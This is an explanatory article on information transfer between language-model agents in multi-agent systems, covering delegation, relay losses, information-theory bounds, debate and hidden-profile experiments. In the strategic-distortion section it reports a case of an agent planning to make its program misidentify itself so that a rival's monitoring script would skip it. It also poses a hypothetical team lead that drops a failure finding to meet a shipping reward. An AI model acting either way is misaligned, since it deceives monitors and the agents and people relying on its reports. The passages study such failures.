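# Information transmission between language-model agents in multi-agent systems

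## How language-model agents pass information to one another

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. On its own it only produces text. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that carries out the actions the model writes (a search, a command, an edit to a file), adds the result to the text the model reads next, and repeats the cycle until the agent reaches its goal or stops. People often describe agents as planning or reasoning. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) caution in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that such words refer to outputs that would accompany planning in a person, and don't imply a humanlike mind. The same caution applies to saying that an agent "knows" or "reports" something.

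In a multi-agent system, several agents work on connected tasks. A senior agent assigns work to other agents or turns their reports into a decision, and a subagent receives a task from a senior agent and reports back. The agents coordinate through instructions, reports and shared notes, which can be very numerous. In September 2026 a system of OpenAI agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents sent 2.7 million messages, and the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

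### What an agent has to go on

A model's context is all the text it can read when it produces its next output, including its standing instructions, the task, the conversation so far, and the results of its searches and commands. The maximum size of the context is called the context window. The model also has general knowledge from its training, which is the same in every copy and does not change with what an agent finds out while working. Two agents that run on the same model therefore have the same general knowledge of Python or French history, but one does not have the results of a test the other ran unless those results are added to its context.

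*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a tuple Φ = (I, C, T, M), where I is an instruction, C a working context, T a set of tools and M a model. The senior agent creates a subagent by filling in these four slots. The subagent then acts only on I and C, so it does not have any information the senior agent left out of them unless it can find that information again with its tools.

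Commercial products work similarly. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a manual for developers who build on the coding agent Claude Code, lists what a new subagent starts with: its own standing instructions, the task text, descriptions of its tools and, usually, a file of project notes. It does not receive the senior agent's conversation, tool results or standing instructions. The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation, which takes up part of its context window.

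### One delegation, step by step

Take a software company that leaves the release of a new version to its agents. A top agent decides whether to ship. It asks a team-lead agent about quality, and the team lead gives the testing to a subagent. (The team lead is thus a senior agent to the subagent and a subagent to the top agent.)

The team lead delegates by calling a tool and writing out the task, which here is to run the 50 tests on the new version and report what fails. In Claude Code, this text is the only content that the senior agent itself passes down, so Anthropic advises developers to include file paths, error messages and earlier decisions in it. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, similarly instructs the senior agent to make every subagent prompt self-contained.

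Systems differ in how much background they add to a task. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), where agents write computer-checkable proofs, the senior agent can attach a style guide or a list of false statements with their counterexamples. In *Hermes* (2026), the subagent never sees the original problem, only the task the senior agent assigns. In the release example, if the task text does not mention that most customers use Windows, the subagent cannot tell that a failure on Windows matters more than one on a rarely used system.

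A subagent has to interpret the message it receives from another agent. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes the interface between the two agents as a natural-language prompt, which the subagent reads in light of its own persona and context. The two agents may therefore attach different meanings to words such as "test" or "fail".

The subagent then runs the tests, opens the logs, and perhaps reruns a failing test on another machine. All of this stays in its own context. The subagent finds that 48 of the 50 tests pass and that both failures occur only on Windows.

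A subagent sends only its final message back to the senior agent. In the system of Ruan and colleagues, this report typically contains a short summary, the relevant files or references, and any error messages. The files let the senior agent return to the evidence. Some systems also label unfinished work. For example, Claude Code marks a report as partial if the subagent ran out of its allotted turns, so that an incomplete test run isn't mistaken for a complete one.

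Finally, the team lead reads the test report alongside others, such as those on security and speed, and writes one message for the top agent. This message condenses thousands of lines of logs into a few sentences. *Hermes*, for example, limits a delegating agent's closing reply to two concise lines and the final answer.

### Why builders divide the work

Every step of that process loses information, but a single agent that reads everything also loses information as its context fills up. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes three faults that grow as an agent works longer in a single context window. The agent may declare the job finished too early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own findings when it has to check them. It also drifts from the original goal, especially after the software has summarised the earlier conversation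 to make room, because each summary the agent then relies on can omit an unusual requirement or a prohibition.

Separate agents with separate contexts avoid some of this. They can also work at the same time, follow specialised instructions, and do without tools that they could misuse. 杨 (2026) reported a test of the idea in *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流*, written for the Chinese news site DoNews. Anthropic hid 70 bugs in a code base of 116,000 lines. A single agent found between 14 and 27 per run, while a senior agent with many subagents consistently found 66. The division of labour may not explain the whole gap, because Anthropic notes that such workflows may use significantly more tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), and extra computation alone should find some extra bugs.

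Adding agents can improve results substantially, worsen them substantially or hardly change them, according to Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) in *The New Science of Managing Agents*. They compared ways of organising agents on 23 very hard mathematical problems, using the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, throughout. Independent agents solved 35% of the problems and a team of four solved 57%. An organisation that worked in phases, exploring alternative ideas and having a team check each promising answer, solved 78%. Each problem accounts for more than four percentage points, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the differences are too large to ignore.

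### The usual arrangements

The simplest layout is the relay chain, in which each agent receives a message from the one before and writes one for the next. Work also often moves over time through handoffs, in which one agent passes unfinished work to another with a written note. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, a scouting agent can leave a memo on useful existing results, and a later proof-writing agent starts from that memo instead of searching again. A weakness of chains is that an early error can pass through every later step. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented supply chain in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". None of the later agents looks at the chart, so the purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books the trucks.

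A hub layout puts one lead agent at the centre. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a lead agent that investigates a fault while subagents search the deployment history, error logs, metrics and support tickets. The agents share a file system, and the lead can ask subagents follow-up questions. The lead's judgement limits the whole system because, as Reid and colleagues point out, the subagents generally cannot see the full task and so cannot notice if it has been divided badly.

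Larger jobs may need several layers of agents. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a planner splits the task into a tree of subtasks. Each subtask at the tip of a branch gets its own orchestrator, which sends out workers and condenses their reports. The planner then merges the results up the tree to the root, summarising each parent task only after all of its children have returned their summaries. Every orchestrator receives the original task along with its own subtask, to guard against narrow views, and each result carries a label for whether the question is resolved or still open. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the system scored 89.73%, a small gain of 2.45 percentage points over a comparison system in which one main agent sends out the subagents directly.

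Agents can also work as peers, without a lead agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, using a shared forum to coordinate and a separate agent to judge the findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents, and within those directories the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The forum seems to have helped mainly by letting agents choose where to search and specialise. Peers have more difficulty when their work is interdependent. In a second experiment, groups of up to 80 agents built a computer game in a shared code repository, and older models merged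 only a small share of the changes they proposed.

Builders combine these layouts. On the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI kept its agents in separate groups, then used its tool Codex to consolidate the most useful insights from each group and passed them to the others. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in its own isolated machine, but all of them shared a code repository and a database in which they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Early attempts at the same proof had failed because agents lost track of the state of the project. A note in a shared database has no particular addressee, and it helps only agents that look it up.

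Nearly all of this traffic is in words, code or structured data, although some experimental systems let models exchange internal numerical states instead.

### How much a message carries

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures in bits how much a reader can learn from a message. Entropy measures the reader's uncertainty about a quantity X before reading. If X takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information measures how much a message M reduces the uncertainty about X on average: I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M), where H(X | M) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading M.

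Suppose one agent observes a fair coin toss and reports the result to another, with an error one time in ten. The second agent can then be 90% sure of the result, which leaves an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The toss had 1 bit of entropy before the report, so the report carried about 0.53 bits. A report that was wrong half the time would carry no information, while one that was always wrong would carry the full bit if the second agent knew to reverse it.

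In the release decision, suppose the top agent knows that two tests failed and thinks it equally likely that the failures share one platform or are unrelated. This is one bit of uncertainty. The message "48 of 50 tests pass" leaves it unchanged, while "Both failures occur only on Windows" removes it. Mutual information counts all bits equally, whether they concern a crash or the colour of a button, but how much a missing bit matters depends on the decision. Communication loss measures this as the fall in the best achievable decision quality when the receiver has only the message and not the evidence behind it.

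### Four ways to the same bad release

Suppose the two failures mean that the program will not start on Windows, which most customers use, and the top agent releases it anyway. That mistake could have happened in at least four ways.

| Fault | Subagent's report | Team lead's message | Top agent's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sent | 48 of 50 pass | 48 of 50 pass | Two stray failures |
| Lost in transit | 48 of 50 pass; both failures only on Windows | 96% pass | Two stray failures |
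| Misread | 48 of 50 pass; both failures only on Windows | 48 of 50 pass; both failures only on Windows | An optional Windows feature is broken |
| Strategically distorted | 48 of 50 pass; both failures only on Windows | 96% pass, from a team lead whose score depends on shipping today | Two stray failures |

If the subagent never reports the Windows finding, agents further up can recover it only by going back to the logs. Agents working as peers can also fail to share what they know. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on a hidden-profile task, in which the shared facts favour a wrong option and the agents can identify the right one only by pooling what each knows privately. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%, compared with nearly 100% for a single agent given all the facts. The scores alone do not distinguish facts that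 no agent mentioned from facts that an agent mentioned but the group disregarded.

Information is lost when a lead agent receives a subagent's finding but leaves it out of its summary. According to the Claude Code manual, the lead agent receives the subagent's final report but may summarise it in its own response, so developers who need the original wording have to ask for it.

A misreading occurs when the top agent receives the right words but misunderstands them. Reid and colleagues give an invented example in which a grid-management agent reports that an electrical substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. A public-relations agent takes "stable" to mean repaired and invites residents to resume normal power use, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. Mutual information doesn't help detect this fault because it measures what an ideal reader could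 extract from the message, and a reader who understood the engineers' term could have extracted everything needed.

Strategic distortion is omission, exaggeration or falsehood that serves the sender's aim by changing what the receiver believes or does. Anthropic observed a clear case when it had three copies of a model rewrite the same program in different languages without telling any of them about the others. One agent planned to have its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

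The team lead's message is identical in the second and fourth rows of the table, so reading the logs will show where the Windows finding disappeared but not why. Agents are easier to study than human staff here because, as Lattimer and colleagues note, researchers can roll them back and replay them. They can give the team lead the same report with and without the reward for shipping today, repeating each condition many times because a model's output varies from run to run. If the team lead omits the Windows finding equally often in both conditions, the reward does not explain the omission, and careless summarising becomes the more likely cause. If the team lead omits it more often when the reward is present, the incentive is shaping the report.

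## Limits on what a message can preserve

Carelessness and rewards can both make a team lead drop the Windows finding, but even a perfectly honest and careful team lead works under a limit. A message written from a body of evidence cannot contain more information about the right answer than the evidence itself. Information theorists call this rule the data processing inequality. If Y is the right answer, C the evidence and M a message made from it, then

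I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

The rule requires only that the writer has no other source of information about Y. It still holds if the writer shortens the evidence, rearranges it or makes random mistakes in copying it.

If the top agent received the full test logs instead of the team lead's message, it could write that message itself, including any errors, and then decide as it would have on receiving it. It would therefore do at least as well as before, and it might do better by using the logs in some other way. Tran and Kiela (2026) use this argument in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* to prove that the lowest achievable error rate with the evidence is never higher than the lowest achievable with only the message.

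A second line of reasoning gives the size of the gap. Once a reader has the evidence, the message adds nothing, so the two together carry I(Y; C) bits about the answer. But the reader could also take the message first and the evidence afterwards, which gives

I(Y; C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M).

The last term is the information that the evidence would still add for someone who has already read the message. It cannot be negative, and it equals zero if the message preserves everything that bears on the answer. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) calls such a message sufficient. A good summary can be sufficient, and it then reaches the upper bound set by the inequality. For example, the message "Both failures occur only on Windows" leaves out thousands of lines of logs but may still be sufficient for the release decision.

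### Networks and relay chains

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, extend the rule from one message to a whole network. In their model, agents may share some evidence, receive messages from earlier agents, and bring in outside signals of their own, such as a test result or a database entry. The last agent makes the decision. They compare the network with an ideal decision-maker who sees all the outside information that entered the network and uses it optimally. No network does better on average than this decision-maker, because the decision-maker could simulate the network and copy its choice.

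The result can be made more precise when no agent brings in new information, as when a planner, a worker, a critic and a reviewer all share one prompt and one set of documents. The design then matters only through the limited-size message that reaches the last agent, so adding a critic makes a difference only if it changes that message.

Ao and colleagues measure the loss in bits, using logarithmic loss. The last agent assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave the right answer. With two possible answers, an agent that is 90% sure of one gets a penalty of 0.15 bits if it is right and 3.32 bits if it is wrong. Under this penalty, the communication loss is exactly I(Y; C | M), the information about the answer Y that is in the evidence C but missing from the message M. Under other scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, the loss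 is similarly the average distance between what an ideal reader would believe with the evidence and what it would believe with only the message.

Along a relay chain, these losses add up. If M₀ is the evidence and M₁ to M_L are the successive messages, the total loss is

I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_{L−1} | M_L).

For example, suppose the logs settle whether the two failed tests share a platform, and the top agent initially considers both possibilities equally likely. Three agents pass the finding along in turn, and each accidentally reverses it one time in ten. The first message is right 90% of the time. The second is right if both agents copied the finding correctly or both reversed it, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same calculation gives 0.756 for the third.

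| What the reader has | Chance that it is right | Uncertainty left (bits) | Loss added (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logs | 100% | 0 | – |
| First message | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Second message | 82% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Third message | 75.6% | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The later agents are as careless as the first, but they lose less information because less remains to lose. No stage can have a negative loss, so a careful agent late in the chain cannot recover what an earlier one dropped unless it goes back to the logs or finds new evidence. Adding agents to the chain does not in itself increase the total loss, because an agent that copies its message perfectly loses nothing.

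### What the relay experiment measured

Ao and colleagues tested relays on 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on many subjects. A single agent running GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly. Accuracy was 41.2% for a relay of two agents, 43.5% for three and 22.5% for five. With o4-mini, accuracy fell from 89.9% for one agent to 37.0% for a relay of three.

The prompts in the paper's appendix explain much of these enormous drops. The first agent receives the question and the options, and is told to write two or three paragraphs on what the question asks and which fields of knowledge it involves, without answering it. The later agents receive neither the question nor the options. In the relay of three, the second agent has to reason through the choices using only that analysis, and the third has to pick a letter using only the second agent's text. If the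 analysis never mentions what option C was, no later agent can work out that C is the right letter.

Much of the missing information was never sent, and the experimenters' instructions discouraged the first agent from sending it. The message had enough room. *StateBridge* (2026) calculates that 64 tokens can carry up to about 1,101 bits, while naming one of four options takes only two bits.

The theorem does not predict drops of this size, since a relay that copied the question word for word would meet all the theorem's conditions and lose nothing. The 22.5% accuracy for five agents is also hard to interpret, because a reader with an empty message could still get 25% by guessing. The 1,993 five-agent runs repeat the same 200 questions, so the difference from 25% may be due to chance. The relay of three agents did no worse than the relay of two, which is consistent with most of the loss occurring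 in the first message.

Another version passed probabilities instead of prose and scored 75.2%. This should be compared with the 58.1% that a three-agent prose relay scored on the same 50 questions, not with the 43.5% from the full set. But the two relays differed in more than format. To state a probability for each option, the first agent had to attempt the question, and the last agent then chose the option with the highest probability, whereas the prose relay was instructed to withhold the answer. A cleaner test of format would let the first agent in both relays answer, one in prose and one in numbers.

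One analysis gives the theory some support. For each question, Ao and colleagues measured how far the relay had moved the model's probabilities for the four letters from the single agent's. Questions with larger shifts tended to have larger falls in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.72 for three agents and 0.44 for five. But the single agent was usually right, so almost any large shift away from its probabilities would have lowered accuracy, whatever caused it.

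### One agent against several on the same budget

Comparisons between one agent and several often unfairly favour the group, because it gets more computation. Tran and Kiela therefore capped the total number of thinking tokens, which a model generates while reasoning before its final answer. They tested four models and five multi-agent designs on two sets of questions that require several linked facts. In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into steps, a series of workers handles them in order, and a final agent combines the results. In the role design, agents work in parallel as solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. The table gives average accuracy over all the models and both question sets.

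| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens the models produced no useful reasoning, so the first row is not very informative. At 1,000 the single agent outperformed every multi-agent design. At 10,000 it still led the sequential design by about four points, but its lead over the others had nearly disappeared. The paper's title therefore fits relays better than multi-agent systems in general. Although the token caps were equal, the single agents used far fewer thinking tokens than the groups, so they are more efficient wherever accuracy is the same.

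Some of the sequential design's errors seem to come from information being lost between agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000 tokens, there were 124 questions that only the single agent got right. In 23 of them, the sequential agents had written the right answer somewhere in their reasoning, but the final reply did not include it. Single agents also leave out correct answers they have written, though less often. This happened in 9 of the 72 questions that only the sequential design got right.

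Tran and Kiela also looked for conditions that would reverse the result. They damaged the context for one model, Qwen3-30B, by replacing tokens with random ones or with a mask symbol. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens, and the sequential design did better when they replaced 70%. Deleting tokens, or adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics, did not produce the same reversal. Intermediate messages would still not have helped an ideal reader of the damaged text, so the reversal comes from how the model reads, which the inequality does not cover.

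### Debate without new evidence

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. If the agents see the evidence only at the start and then read only the previous round's answers, the debate is a relay chain. *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) applies the data processing inequality to this case to show that each round's answers can carry no more information about the evidence than the previous round's answers. The theorem assumes that the agents run on the same model and that the protocol combines their answers symmetrically. Its most important condition is that the evidence never reappears, because the bound no longer applies if the agents reread it.

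Shin tested debates on 300 scientific claims, scoring how well the supplied evidence supported the statements in each answer. One debate format kept 88% of the accuracy of a single answer, while its support score fell by 43%. The support score of a format that ended in a majority vote fell to 1.7% of the original, but its output was a verdict of about 30 characters, with almost no statements to score. That format was 53.6% accurate, against 58.8% for a single answer. A bare verdict may be enough for a senior agent that only has to act on it, but the agent cannot check from the verdict alone whether it is sound. When a checking agent went back to the evidence in each round, the support score recovered to 98% of the original, compared with 88% for a similar question-and-answer procedure that did not return to the evidence.

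Many debates are not closed in this way. In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), every agent receives the original question again in each round, so Shin's bound does not apply. Discussion still added little. With five agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a simple majority vote on their first answers averaged 76.9% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best debate format and 72.1% for a single agent.

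Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent's belief works like a tally and each answer from a peer adds one vote. Suppose an agent's tally stands at six votes for the right answer and four against, and five peers each have a 60% chance of being right. The agent can expect three more votes for and two against, which makes nine out of fifteen, or 60% again. A particular debate may go well or badly, but the average belief in the right answer stays where it started. (Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.)

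The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) changes this assumption so that agents give more weight to confident peers. If confidence correlates with correctness, the average belief drifts towards the right answer. More varied starting answers also help, because they raise the chance that at least one agent starts out right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the tally model with an earlier theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which discussion can beat a majority vote if at least one agent begins with a response that strongly fits the correct answer. The two results do not conflict, since they describe different agents. Debate can help when agents can recognise a good answer, even if few of them could have produced it.

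### Why a shorter message can help a real reader

The data processing inequality assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the problem with an intercepted, coded military message. By Shannon's measure, the message carries much information about the enemy's plans, but it is useless to anyone who cannot break the code. Decoding it adds no information in Shannon's sense but makes the information usable, so the inequality can fail for readers with limited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar objection and proposes a measure of what a computationally limited observer can learn from data.

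Mathematics is the extreme case because the statement of a problem already determines its answer. An ideal reasoner would therefore learn nothing new from a message containing the full proof. All the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged about the Navier–Stokes problem would be worthless if judged by information theory alone.

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) directly studies the gain from shortening text. One model, the compressor, summarizes a long document to help answer a particular question, and another, the predictor, answers the question from the summary alone. On questions about long patient records, summaries from compressors with 7–8 billion parameters led to answers four percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's answers from the full records. The summaries cannot have contained more information about the answers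 than the records did, so the gain probably came from the predictor making better use of a short, relevant text than of a long one. On financial reports, the summaries led to slightly lower accuracy, 97% of what GPT-4o achieved with the full text.

The quality of the summary mattered more than the size of the model that read it. Enlarging the compressor from roughly 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy on the patient records by 60% in relative terms, while enlarging the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by at most 12%. This fits the inequality, since a better predictor cannot use facts that the summary left out. But the comparison starts with a very weak compressor and an already strong predictor, so it does not mean that builders should always enlarge the compressor first. Of the compressors' errors, 36% were wrong answers, 33% were missing answers, and 30%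 were missing details.

He and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between document and summary, which rose with the size of the compressor and broadly tracked performance. Their estimate measures how much more probable the summary is given its own document than given the other documents in the set. It therefore captures information about the document, not about the answer. A summary could score well by including a patient's name and rare diagnosis while omitting the one blood test the question was about.

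*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the ideal-reader assumption more directly. A sender with a broad view of the task advised a receiver that had to choose the next step, including which file or other item to work on. The receiver got either no message, the sender's whole context, or a message of at most 128 tokens. The table gives the share of steps on which the receiver chose correctly in ContextBench, which tests how well coding agents find the relevant parts of a program.

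| Receiver and sender | No message | Whole context | Short message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, advised by a much larger Qwen model | 63.3% | 29.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, advised by a copy of itself | 63.3% | 29.4% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4, advised by a copy of itself | 60.0% | 77.7% | 85.3% |

An ideal reader could never do worse with the whole context than with none of it, because it could ignore the extra text. The small Qwen model did far worse. A short message from a larger model helped it, but one from a copy of itself did more harm than good, so shortening is no use if the sender cannot tell what matters. GPT-5.4 gained from a short message even though sender and receiver were the same model. (The pair did use more computation than the receiver alone, since the sender also had to read the context.)

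Messages can also make a receiver less accurate. On ToolSandbox, a test of software tool use, the small receiver chose correctly 88.9% of the time without a message and 65.3% with one from the larger model. Xie and colleagues prove that this can happen even when a message is sufficient, meaning that it contains everything the receiver needs. In their example, a limited receiver makes no errors with the raw context but does little better than chance with a shorter, sufficient message, because it cannot use the information in that form.

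### When dividing the work pays

Splitting a long input among several agents helps when a single agent would lose more accuracy to the input's length than the split system loses through its messages. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the share of the ideal score that a system keeps as a product of three factors. The first is the share an ideal reader could still achieve using perfect reports on the separate parts. The second reflects how well the real senior agent combines those reports, and the third accounts for the workers' own errors. If the factors are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, the system keeps about 77% of the ideal score. Only the first factor measures information that perfect reports would leave out. The other two come from imperfect agents, and a single agent that reads everything also makes more errors as the text gets longer.

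If a single agent's loss grows faster than linearly with input length, while each worker's loss on a fixed-size part stays bounded, then splitting the input among workers must give better results beyond some length. Xu and colleagues tested this with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Splitting helped with finding a number in a long list, answering questions and summarising, and it let weaker models outperform GPT-4o reading the whole input at once. It made little difference for looking up a single entry, and it did poorly on identifying a character from dialogue, where the clues were scattered across the text. The models date from 2024, so the lengths at which splitting starts to help may be different for current ones.

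Whether the workers' reports are sufficient can depend on what the senior agent asks for. To find the second-smallest number in a long list divided among workers, a planning agent in the system of Xu and colleagues asked each worker for the two smallest numbers in its part. These reports are sufficient however long the list is, and the senior agent only has to sort them. The more natural request, for only the second-smallest number in each part, would fail whenever the two smallest numbers in the whole list were in different parts.

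Software reviews are often easy to divide among agents, since an agent can find many bugs without reading the entire code base. That may partly explain why Anthropic's team of subagents found many more of the hidden bugs than a single agent did. The single agent had access to the same code, but the result doesn't contradict the theorem about ideal decision-makers because that agent wasn't ideal.

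An ideal reader benefits only from new evidence. Ao and colleagues wrote 200 questions about invented entities that no model could know from training. A single agent scored 24.3% on them, and 82.7% when it could look the entities up. On the ordinary exam questions, accuracy was lower with access to Wikipedia (87.2%) than without it (90.7%). An extra tool could not make an ideal reasoner less accurate, but the drop may have little to do with Wikipedia, because the agent without the tool was told to think step by step, while the agent with it was told to reply with only a letter.

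Likewise, a reviewer that reruns the failed tests can make a better release decision possible than the team lead's summary allows, but one that only rereads the summary cannot. Rereading may still help real agents, which often miss things the first time. Ao and colleagues show that, if doubt remains after checking, the best rule is to call in a person whenever the expected loss from the automated decision exceeds the expected loss from the review, including delay and the person's own mistakes. Disagreement between the agents or a long discussion is not a sufficient reason by itself.

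## Choosing what to send and using what arrives

New evidence helps a senior agent only if a message includes the relevant part and the senior agent uses it correctly. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen separate three requirements. The message format must be able to carry what the decision needs (sufficiency), the sender must pick out the relevant facts (selection), and the receiver must draw the right conclusion from them (utilization). Because a wrong decision looks the same whichever requirement fails, they built small tasks whose ideal answer they could calculate exactly, and recorded which facts reached the deciding agent.

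### Honest estimates that say nothing

Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, another knows which type the warehouse delivered, and a senior agent has to decide whether the two match. All four combinations are equally likely. If each agent reports the type it saw, the senior agent can tell whether they match. If each instead reports its estimate of the probability of a match, both will say 50% whatever they saw, because the other connector is equally likely to be either type. The senior agent learns nothing from these estimates, even though they are honest and accurate.

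The communication loss, measured as the mutual information missing from the messages, is therefore as large as it can be. With both connector types the remaining uncertainty is zero, and with both probability reports it is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. (This is one bit. Nats use natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2.)

Probability reports can be enough when each agent's evidence bears on the answer independently. In another of the tasks, a machine has an even chance of being faulty. Three agents all see the result of an inspection that is right 75% of the time, and each also reads its own sensor, which is right 70% of the time. Suppose the inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault. The inspection makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1, and a sensor multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, so each agent reports odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, but this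 counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the extra counts and leaves about 38 to 1, or 97%, which is what a reader of all four results would conclude. In general, for n agents,

logit P(all evidence) = Σ logit Pᵢ − (n − 1) logit P(shared evidence),

where Pᵢ is the probability that agent i reports and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Simply averaging the three reports would give 87.5%, which is too low.

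The formula doesn't work for the connectors, because neither type is informative without the other. Chu and Shen tested the formula on a fuller version of that task, in which the product also has to meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining the probability reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases with each of three models, while passing on the specifications gave the right answer in all 60. Always answering "incompatible" would have scored about as well as combining the reports, since 46 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product are incompatible.

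Two of the three models had calculated their probabilities exactly right, so better estimates would not have helped. The same thing could happen in a software release. One subagent finds that the new version needs a recent graphics driver, another finds that most customers have an old one, and both honestly report a low risk of failure.

### Asking first

An agent that sends facts instead of estimates has to decide which facts to send. In a third task, one agent has a manual that states whether a machine needs service for each of 16 or 64 error codes, and a second agent knows which code has come up. If the first agent has to write without knowing the code, it must send every entry to be sure of including the right one, which takes about 64 bits for the longer manual. If the second agent sends the code first, that message takes six bits and the reply takes one.

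Chu and Shen tested two sizes of Qwen3.5 with messages limited to 64 tokens in total. Asking first gave 100 correct answers out of 100 with both sizes. A simple program that sent as many entries as would fit led to 74 correct answers. It sent seven entries, and the right one was among them in only 29 cases. When language models had to pick the entries themselves, they sent fewer than seven, and the final reader got 66 or 69 answers right. When all the agents knew the code from the start, both the program and asking first scored 100.

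A more compact format can make asking first unnecessary. When the program compressed the manual into hexadecimal digits, all 64 entries fitted within the limit, and asking first no longer had any advantage. The same compression fitted a manual of 1,024 entries into 256 tokens. The larger Qwen model received this complete manual every time, but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly with its reasoning capped at 4,096 tokens. With a cap of 32,768 and the same message, it got all 25 right, so the three errors came from how the model processed the message, not from missing information. Asking first also scored 25 out of 25 and delivered only 28 tokens, but it used about eight times as much computation because several agents had to reason in turn.

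Asking first works only if the agent's message includes the error code. Google's small model Gemma-4-E4B left the code out in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first did slightly worse for it than sending entries blindly (35 correct answers against 37). Whenever both the code and the right entry arrived, the answer was correct. The smaller Qwen model occasionally left out the code too. All 18 of its errors in exchanges of this kind occurred when the code was missing, and in 17 of them the reader gave its answer with complete certainty. A reader that noticed the code was missing could have answered 50% or asked again.

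Some omissions came from the instructions. When agents discussed the product orders in turn, the two Qwen models got 50 and 53 of the 60 cases right, and in every case they got wrong, the reader lacked a fact it needed. The software's instructions recommended that the first speaker send at most two facts, although that speaker held three relevant ones and had room for all of them. Agents that chose their facts separately, with advice to send up to four, got at least 59 of the 60 cases right.

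### Facts that only one agent has

In these tasks, the agents knew what kind of information the others held, but agents often don't. Social psychologists devised hidden-profile tasks to study this problem in human groups, and researchers now use them to study language models.

Suppose four agents have to hire either Ana or Ben. All four know three of Ben's strengths and one of Ana's. Each also knows one more of Ana's strengths that the others don't. If every strength counts equally, each agent starts with three points for Ben and two for Ana, so all four prefer Ben. Together, however, they know five of Ana's strengths and only three of Ben's. If they start by comparing their preferences, they will find that they agree, and they will hire Ben even though Ana is the stronger candidate.

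*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. Averaged over 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. The best groups, running Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1%. Larger groups seemed to gain less from discussion. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by one point in groups of seven, though each group size had different tasks and most sizes had only five to seven.

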